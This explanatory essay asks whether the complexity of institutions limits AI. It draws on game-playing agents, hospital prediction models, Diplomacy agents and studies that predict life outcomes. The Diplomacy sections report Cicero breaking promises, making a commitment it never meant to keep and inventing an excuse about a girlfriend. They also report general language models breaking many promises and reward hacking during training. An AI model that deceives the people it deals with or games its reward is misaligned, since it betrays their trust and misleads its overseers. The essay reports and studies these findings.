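# Whether the complexity of human institutions is a distinct barrier for AI

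## What the claim says, and how games differ from institutions

Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Poker and many video games followed. Many people have argued that institutions are so much more complex than games that AI will struggle to predict them or act well in them, and will keep struggling even as it improves at other things. An institution here means a lasting arrangement of people, rules and customs through which things get done, such as a firm, market, school system or government.

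Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave an early form of the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). He said that games are "a very, very unusual thing", and he was not sure that the ideas behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would generalise.

Later writers address institutions more directly. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Beyond Language Models*, sorts problems into digital, physical and social realms, each more complex than the last, and says today's language models have mastered only the digital one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, argues that no AI could have foreseen in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, because such an outcome depends on too many factors and social interactions for anyone to have adequate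 data. His book *Imperfect Oracle* (2025) treats this as a lasting limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the work of the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, emphasises that public offices have to choose between aims that share no common scale. Others make narrower claims. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

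These are different arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move (**p**) and a single number, v, that estimates how the game will end. To pick a move, the program plays out continuations on its own internal copy of the game, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. During training it ran 800 of these simulations for every move. The search produces better move probabilities, **π**, than the network does alone.

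The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's move preferences towards what the search found, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network then plays more games against copies of itself. Improving a system through very many such games is called self-play.

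AlphaZero began with random moves and no human games. To train it for chess, 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

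The size of a game did not seem to matter much. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10⁷¹ possible positions for shogi, or Japanese chess, and 10⁴⁷ for chess, yet AlphaZero passed the leading shogi program in under two hours. That program was probably easier to beat than the chess program Stockfish. If institutions are harder for AI, a larger number of possible states is probably not the whole reason.

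### What a hospital or a firm has instead

AlphaZero benefited from fixed rules, a full view of the board, an exact simulator, a clear score and millions of practice games.

The rules of chess stay the same over time and from place to place, but conditions in hospitals do not. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university switched them off in April 2020. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery,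 so the remaining patients were sicker. They did not measure accuracy, so the study shows that the model's surroundings had changed but not that its predictions had got worse. Moving a model to a different hospital can be just as hard. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, reports that when outside researchers checked the same model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

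AI also has less complete information in institutions than in games like chess. AlphaZero's input included everything relevant to a chess position, even castling rights and repeated positions. A medical record omits much of what the doctor saw, and the gaps can badly mislead a program that learns from it. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) gives a simple example. Suppose doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients still die more often than healthy ones. A program that has no data on how sick each patient was will find that treatment is correlated with death, and may conclude that the best policy is never to treat anyone. A firm also lacks information whenever it negotiates, because the other side doesn't reveal its lowest price.

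Still, hidden information alone does not defeat AI. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play, without seeing their cards.

AlphaZero's simulator was exact because the programmers had given it the complete rules, so it could predict exactly what position a line of play would lead to. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results had come from settings that people could simulate perfectly, whereas simulations of a robot arm missed the details of touch needed to screw on a bottle cap. Nobody has a program that simulates a hospital ward, with its staff, patients and their relatives, nearly as accurately as programs simulate chess. A firm also can't test next year's price rise in private to see which customers leave. However, MuZero, a later DeepMind system, matched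 AlphaZero's level without being given the rules, by learning its own model of each game. But it learned that model from a practically unlimited supply of games, and the rules of each game stayed the same throughout.

Firms and governments differ from games most in how their results are scored. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and both players accept the result. In IEEE Spectrum's *For Better AI, Turn Up the Contrast on Reality* (2019), an engineer recalls deciding as a manager who got raises, who got promoted and who got fired. People kept asking what algorithm was behind the decisions, and the engineer admits to having wanted one too. Scoring is even harder for public bodies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying "you can't optimize a trade-off." Its example is the Works Progress Administration, the American job-creation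 agency of the 1930s, which had to stimulate the economy and also give immediate help to the unemployed. More of one could mean less of the other, and no formula set how much of one to give up for the other.

Developers can always choose something measurable and optimise that. Microsoft did so in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. As Domingos tells it, Tay learned to use racist insults because they engaged people best, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

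A hospital cannot let a program practice by trying treatments on patients to see what happens. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) lists the cost, the uncontrolled risk, and the ethical and legal objections. Programs usually learn from old records instead, but these cover only what doctors did. A program trained on them cannot try other treatments, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains, and has few or no examples of many possible choices. One policy learned this way recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. A firm's largest decisions provide even fewer examples, since a chief executive might carry out two or three big mergers in a career, each in a different market.

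Libratus couldn't see the whole game and MuZero wasn't given the rules, but both still had a clear score and as much practice as their computers could supply. Those two features look the hardest to replace.

### Four limits

An institution can frustrate an AI system in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A *limit on prediction* exists when even the best possible forecast would often be wrong, because nothing that can be known in advance determines the outcome. For example, no amount of studying past lottery draws will reveal the next winning numbers.

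A *limit on learning* exists when someone could predict or manage the system better, but there are too few trials, too little data or no accurate simulator to learn from. Most couples, for example, plan only one wedding, so they can't use what they learn from it to plan another.

A *limit on goals* exists when there is no agreed score for ranking outcomes, and so no settled objective to optimise. For example, some members of a family may want a beach holiday and others a mountain holiday, with no agreed standard for deciding which is better.

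A *limit on access* exists when the needed information, permission, trust or speed of response must come from other people, and thinking harder cannot provide it. For example, a tenant who knows exactly what is wrong with the boiler still has to wait for the landlord to approve the repair.

Three of these closely resemble constraints listed by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei asks what would hold back an AI much smarter than people, and names the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He does not list disagreement over goals separately. He expects many of the constraints to loosen with time, since a capable AI could design new ways to collect data or help to reform clinical trials. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply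 on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but argues that institutional and legal constraints will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. That dispute is mostly about access, so better forecasting methods would not settle it.

### Irreducible error

The limit on prediction can be made exact. Suppose a program forecasts a number y, such as the days a patient will spend in hospital, from information x, such as the patient's record. Let f(x) be the true average of y among all patients with that same record. The program's forecast, f̂(x), depends on which data it happened to train on. Averaged over patients and over possible training sets, the squared error splits into three parts:

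E[(y − f̂(x))²] = Var(y | x) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is how much patients with identical records differ from one another. Bias is how far off the program's forecasts are on average, and variance is how much they change from one training set to another.

Suppose half the patients with a certain record stay four days and half stay eight. The true average is six, and every patient's stay differs from it by two days, so the noise is 2² = 4. If the program forecasts six days when trained on one year's data and eight when trained on another's, its average forecast is seven. That is one day too high, so the squared bias is 1. Each forecast is one day from that average, so the variance is also 1. These add up to an average squared error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Calculating the error directly gives the same result, since forecasting six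 gives an average squared error of 4, forecasting eight gives (16 + 0)/2 = 8, and the mean of 4 and 8 is 6.

More data would reduce the variance and a better model would reduce the bias, but neither would reduce the 4. The 4 is the irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that no model using the same information could remove.

The words "using the same information" matter because the amount of noise depends on what the record includes. Suppose the four-day patients all have someone at home to look after them, and the eight-day patients do not. Adding that fact to the record reduces the noise to zero. The stays were predictable all along, but the record lacked something the families knew. If instead the longer stays come from infections that strike at random on the third day, nothing known at admission will help. This is also why Sunstein can blame AI's failure to predict a coin flip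 on missing data rather than randomness. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, but argues that nobody could ever collect that much data. A measured floor on error therefore always applies to a particular set of data, which leaves open how much more anyone could realistically find out.

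### Three tests for a distinct barrier

None of this shows that complexity is a barrier for AI in particular. From here on, a "distinct barrier" means an obstacle that comes from the complexity of institutions, persists as AI becomes more capable in general, and hinders AI more than people. We can ask whether each case meets these three conditions.

Whether AI does worse with institutions than its general ability would suggest depends on how able it is in general, and that has changed enormously since 2018. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game. The leading systems of late 2026 are general-purpose language models, which can also work as AI agents, using tools and taking many steps by themselves to reach a goal they are given. In 2024 Amodei listed proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch among the abilities of a powerful AI that did not yet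 exist. As of December 2026, AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The poor performance of a hospital alert system from 2020 is therefore weak evidence about these models.

Both successes, however, come from fields that resemble games. A computer can check a formal proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports researchers' view that coding is a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback. Language models, though, are trained on a vast amount of writing about hospitals, firms and governments, so they do not start from random moves as AlphaZero did, and the lack of a simulator should hurt them less.

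Many gaps in AI's abilities have closed as models improved, so it matters whether this one persists. In February 2018 Quanta Magazine described StarCraft II, a video game with a hidden map and thousands of moves per match, as a game AI still could not beat. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league the following year. One bad result is therefore weak evidence that a gap will last, and a series of results from successive models on the same task is much more informative.

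Whether institutional complexity limits AI more than people is the question that versions of the claim most often skip. Doctors have no simulator of their patients either, and managers also have to act without an agreed score. Sunstein says that no human could have predicted the outcomes he thinks AI would have missed. Such a limit caps what AI can add but doesn't put it at a disadvantage to people, and he allows that AI may still forecast better than they do. Limits on access are the most likely to affect AI more than people, since an experienced manager often has colleagues' trust and the legal authority to sign, and a newly installed AI system has neither.

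## Diplomacy, the board game closest to politics

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. Like chess, it has fixed rules and a clear score, and a program can play as many practice games as its computers allow. But nobody gets far without help from rivals, who are free to lie about what they will do. The game therefore tests whether AI can win people's cooperation, which is one of the things that makes institutions hard, without most of the other difficulties.

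The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, which count as points. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. All seven players then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Every unit has a strength of one and each support adds one, so a lone army cannot dislodge a lone defender. Attackers usually need support from a neighbouring player, and the rules allow that player to break a promise to provide it.

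A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Most games end without such a win, and a common scoring system then gives each player a share of the score proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. If the last three players hold 16, 12 and 6, they score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, which is the baseline for the seven-player scores below.

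### Why self-play stops being enough

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself. This can work because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that cannot lose on average, provided the players take each side equally often. Some forms of self-play are certain to find it, given enough computing power.

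In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability will break even on average against anyone. If a program plays rock too often, the copies it trains against learn to play paper more, and training gradually corrects the habit. Once the program reaches the balanced strategy, no opponent can beat it on average.

Suppose a program has to learn which side of the road to drive on. When two drivers meet, each gets 1 point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 if they crash. If a share p of the other drivers keep left, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p, so left is better whenever p is above one half.

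Suppose 51% of system A's copies happen to start out driving on the left. Driving on the left then scores 0.51 and driving on the right scores 0.49, so training moves a few more copies to the left, which raises the score for left further, until all of them drive there. System B starts at 49% and ends up on the right by the same process. Each system now scores a perfect 1 among its own copies, but a car from A scores 0 on B's roads. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no driver can gain by switching alone. More self-play would not help A, because every driver in its own games keeps left, so it would have to observe B's traffic to learn that B's cars keep right.

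### An agent with the wrong conventions

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research ran into this problem with DORA, the agent they describe in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). DORA learned entirely from self-play, in a version of Diplomacy where players cannot talk. The game has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per turn.

DORA played top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. The players could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance.

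In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. They compared DORA with two agents built on human games. DipNet, described in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), imitates the moves in about 150,000 human games, and the stronger SearchBot adds a search for better moves. The researchers also trained an agent that started from human play and then improved through self-play.

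| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

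A difference in skill alone does not explain these scores. If DORA won only 11% among SearchBots because it was the weaker player, SearchBot should not have scored just 1.1% among DORAs. The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence, because they used the same method with different random starting points, yet each scored far below the par of 14.3% among copies of the other. If one had simply been more skilful, it should have scored above par.

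Conventions matter even when players can't talk, because a support order has to match the supported move exactly. When two allies target a third player, either can attack while the other supports, but the attack fails if both attack or both support. An agent that always follows one convention will keep failing among players who follow the other.

SearchBot and DipNet are only stand-ins for people, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the self-play method also did poorly in games with several human players. The number of players is probably not the problem in itself, since self-play from scratch had already produced superhuman play in multiplayer poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play worked there because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

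### How Cicero works

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* introduced Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, including conversation. Cicero still used self-play, but its designers tied it to human behaviour at every stage.

Researchers began with records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of these included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in all. A model learned from these records to predict what a person would do, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone was fragile, partly because the model could pick up accidental correlations between what people wrote and what they did. It would also have copied people's mistakes.

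The second part, a planning method called piKL, looks for better moves without straying far from human ones. It assumes that each player picks a policy π, a probability for each possible action, to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here u is the player's expected score given what the other players are likely to do, and τ is the policy the imitation model predicts. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ and is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for a given departure. If the other players' policies are fixed, the probability of each action a under the best π is proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

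Suppose that in some position people support their ally 90% of the time and attack the ally 10% of the time, and that attacking would raise a player's expected score by 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the formula puts the chance of an attack at 12%, slightly above the human rate. For its own moves Cicero used a much smaller λ of 0.003, and in this example it would attack. The larger λ kept its predictions of other players close to human behavior, while the smaller one let its own moves differ more from human play when that improved its expected score.

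Messages from other players changed τ, and therefore the plan. In one test position, Cicero was fighting England and proposed a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences. In a third version, England asked for a retreat that would have left Cicero exposed, and the planner did not give up the key regions.

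The third part was a language model that wrote the messages. It had 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and the team trained it further on the human conversations. They labelled each training message with the moves it implied the sender and recipient would make. During play, the planner supplied those moves and the model wrote a message to fit them. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help produced "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 positions and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the board. Further filters removed nonsense and messages that would give away too much to an enemy.

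### How well Cicero played and negotiated

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. The league did not tell players which games included an AI, and only one player mentioned afterwards having suspected Cicero was one. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short negotiations may have helped to hide its mistakes.

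Cicero's developers described it as largely honest because it wrote messages to match the moves it planned to make. But it recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise and drop it a minute later. *AI Deception* (2023) goes further and describes a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero gave a human player an excuse involving a girlfriend.

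These examples were selected, so they don't show how often Cicero deceived people compared with how often people deceive each other. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 new games in which the human players knew they faced a bot. Their software compared what each player had agreed to with what the player then did, and flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the exact rates are unreliable. Yet people suspected that 14% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans.

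Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. Comparing players who held the same country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with 7.9 supply centres on average and humans with 1.0, but as Italy the two were nearly level. Copies of Cicero also usually outnumbered the humans, and being outnumbered in this way had badly hurt the outsiders who played among copies of DORA.

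Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested persuasion. Players entered their intended moves before they began talking, and an attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient switched to a move the sender had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people, and Cicero in only 10.9%. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero, copies that exchanged meaningful messages about moves gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Playing France rather than Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres. So Cicero probably owed most of its success to tactics and to predicting people's moves, with persuasion adding little.

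It is hard to tell how much of the persuasion gap came from lack of skill. People got better at spotting Cicero as each game went on, and they lied to it more, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of those to other humans. Meta had kept quiet about the AI in its own trial partly for this reason. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that in earlier games without talk, some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. Such distrust is a limit on access rather than skill, and a more eloquent Cicero might have faced it too.

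Cicero modeled how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. This weakness would matter much more in a firm, where colleagues may deal with each other for years.

### General language models at the table

Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy, but by 2025 language models with no special training could play the full game from a written description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model. Their score adds up years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 came top with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

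The models still made basic errors, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. Duffy and colleagues looked more closely at four of the models and found that these broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Some of the weakness came from the prompts. One small model won three games in ten with the original prompt and nine in ten with a prompt that urged it to attack. Every, a technology publication, described a later contest in which GPT-5 also improved sharply when given a more aggressive prompt.

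Developers can also train a general model on the game itself. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-235B this way for about $30,000. One training run improved the model's play and another did not. They also found reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in ways its designers did not intend. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that, in the version of the game without talk, a fine-tuned language model averaged 23% against a pool of specialist agents that included Cicero, though with Cicero's search switched off.

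These results show that a program no longer needs to train on millions of Diplomacy messages to negotiate in a way that other players can follow. It learns much of that skill from ordinary human writing. None of the studies tested a general model against skilled people at full Diplomacy, so they do not show whether one would beat Cicero's record. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026.

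*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and that training on human games brought their tactics closer to those of people. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people played against AI agents in a different game, with secret goals and non-binding deals. The humans preferred simpler deals and were less reliable partners. They accepted offers without a counteroffer 56% of the time, compared with 68% for the agents. An agent that had practised only with other models would therefore overestimate how much people would cooperate. Prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22% to 33%.

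### Conventions as something to learn

DORA's failure is evidence for part of the claim about institutions. People coordinate through customs that are not in the rules, and DORA could not have discovered its opponents' customs with more computing power. But this was a limit on learning, and recorded human games were enough to overcome it. Cicero came out about a year after DORA. Evidently, AI can reach the level of good human players even in a game that requires other people's cooperation.

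The problem also applies to people. A person playing against six DORAs would probably do about as badly as SearchBot did. People have an advantage in games against other people because they have spent their lives among them, and a model trained on human writing now shares some of that advantage.

It is unclear how far Cicero's solution would carry over to a firm or a ministry. Cicero could learn from 125,000 games that all used the same map and rules. Many of a company's customs, such as who must hear about a decision before the meeting where it is announced, are peculiar to that company, and few are recorded. Cicero could also calculate exactly how a given set of orders would change the board, and its league games stopped at the end of the game year 1908 with a score that everyone accepted. A merger or a school reform has no set end, and the people involved may still disagree years later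 about whether it worked.

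## Predicting individual lives and survey answers

Cicero only had to predict what other players would do in the next few minutes, and could learn from many thousands of earlier games. Courts, banks and child-protection agencies try to predict what will happen to one person over months or years. Researchers have tested how well machine learning can make such predictions, and more recently whether language models can predict a particular person's survey answers.

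### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, a disproportionate share of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes and gave the children vocabulary tests.

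The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They released the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring. Researchers had to predict six of those outcomes: the child's grade point average (GPA, from 1 to 4), the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether it had gone through an eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, using many different methods, so one team's poor choices could not explain a bad overall result.

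The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving everyone the same average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average among the families used for training. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does only as well as predicting ȳ for every family scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

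Suppose four children have GPAs of 2.4, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.6, and the training average is 3.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.80 in total. A model predicts 2.8 for the first two children and 3.2 for the last two. Each prediction is off by 0.4, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, and R² is 1 − 0.64/0.80 = 0.20. The model's predictions are more accurate overall than the average, but they rank the second child below the third, who had a lower GPA.

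That is roughly the level the best teams reached. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give top scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. This matters for eviction, which only 6% of the training families had gone through.

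The teams also gained little from having so many variables. The organisers' benchmark was a simple regression that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others.

The 160 sets of predictions were also very similar. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The teams mostly failed on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in a Harvard Data Science Review interview that the results were a real surprise, and that he must have thought machine learning was "somehow magic".

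The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

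A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But a regression using only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height as well as the best model did. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning methods on data from half of the families. They say it is an open question how well newer methods would do on these data.

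### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to interview 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many of the children because their grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The lead interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's error into irreducible error and learning error, which combines the bias and variance described earlier. Four of the children show where irreducible error can come from.

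Four of the children show where irreducible error can come from.

| Child | Predicted GPA | Actual GPA | What the interviews revealed | Could the survey have captured it by age nine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died and her mother became depressed | No, it happened later |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, often playing video games | No, it happened later |
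| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives gave her family housing and work | Yes, but it did not ask |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had severe, sometimes physical, conflict with her mother | Only roughly, since "not very close" was the lowest answer available |

Nobody could have foreseen Bella's father's death from what was known when she was nine, so her case shows a limit on prediction. Another survey question might have helped in Lola's case, but Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that would have helped with most children. Both explanations also came after the fact. Many children lose a parent and still do well at school, so a model that knew about the death might still have got Bella's grades wrong.

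Learning error arises because there are many more possible records than families. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² different records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so nobody could observe the average outcome for each one. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, researchers would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 training families. Asking more questions to catch cases like Lola's makes this problem worse unless the researchers also find more families.

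The interviews could not show how much of the total error was irreducible. Sara McLanahan, who led the family study, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing some important variables.

### Larger datasets and newer models

Government registers cover far more people than any survey. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. The researchers turned each person's diagnoses, jobs, salaries and house moves between 2008 and 2015 into a sequence of events, like words in a sentence, and used it to predict early death and personality. According to *ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper on predicting heart disease, life2vec scored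 0.41 for early death on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A Dutch competition gives a better idea of what large datasets add. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. Some teams had registers covering the whole Dutch population aged 18 to 45, about six million people, while others had a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

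The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it identified did have one. Its F1 score in the competition, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 0.59. This winning model was a combination of decision trees, a more conventional method than the fine-tuned language model and the version of life2vec that each scored 0.57. Accuracy barely improved once the training data included more than about 100,000 people.

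The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, even though it was trained on fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model also made smaller errors when the researchers compared both models on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they planned to have children. Predictions based on those answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models did better.

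Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error came from luck. They simulated people whose intentions were fully known and never changed, leaving only chance in conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. The best possible F1 on the survey was still between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. So biological luck explains part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score of 1, but probably not most of it. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck, such as a couple splitting up.

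Language models may still help when data are scarce. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapted one to the life histories of about 65,000 people and found that it outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. This suggests that transformers don't always need millions of records. But the model's predictions could still be inaccurate, since the older models often do little better than predicting the average.

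### Simulating particular people

Researchers can also give a language model information about someone and ask it to answer questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants described their lives and opinions, then completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and compared its answers with the participant's own.

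The original version became known for 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone gives the same answer to 80 questions out of 100 the second time, and the model matches 68 of the original answers, its score is 68/80 = 85%, even though it got 68% of the answers right.

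The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and gives the raw figures. The right-hand column below shows each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's original answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude, told only the person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
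| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A smaller model given both and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

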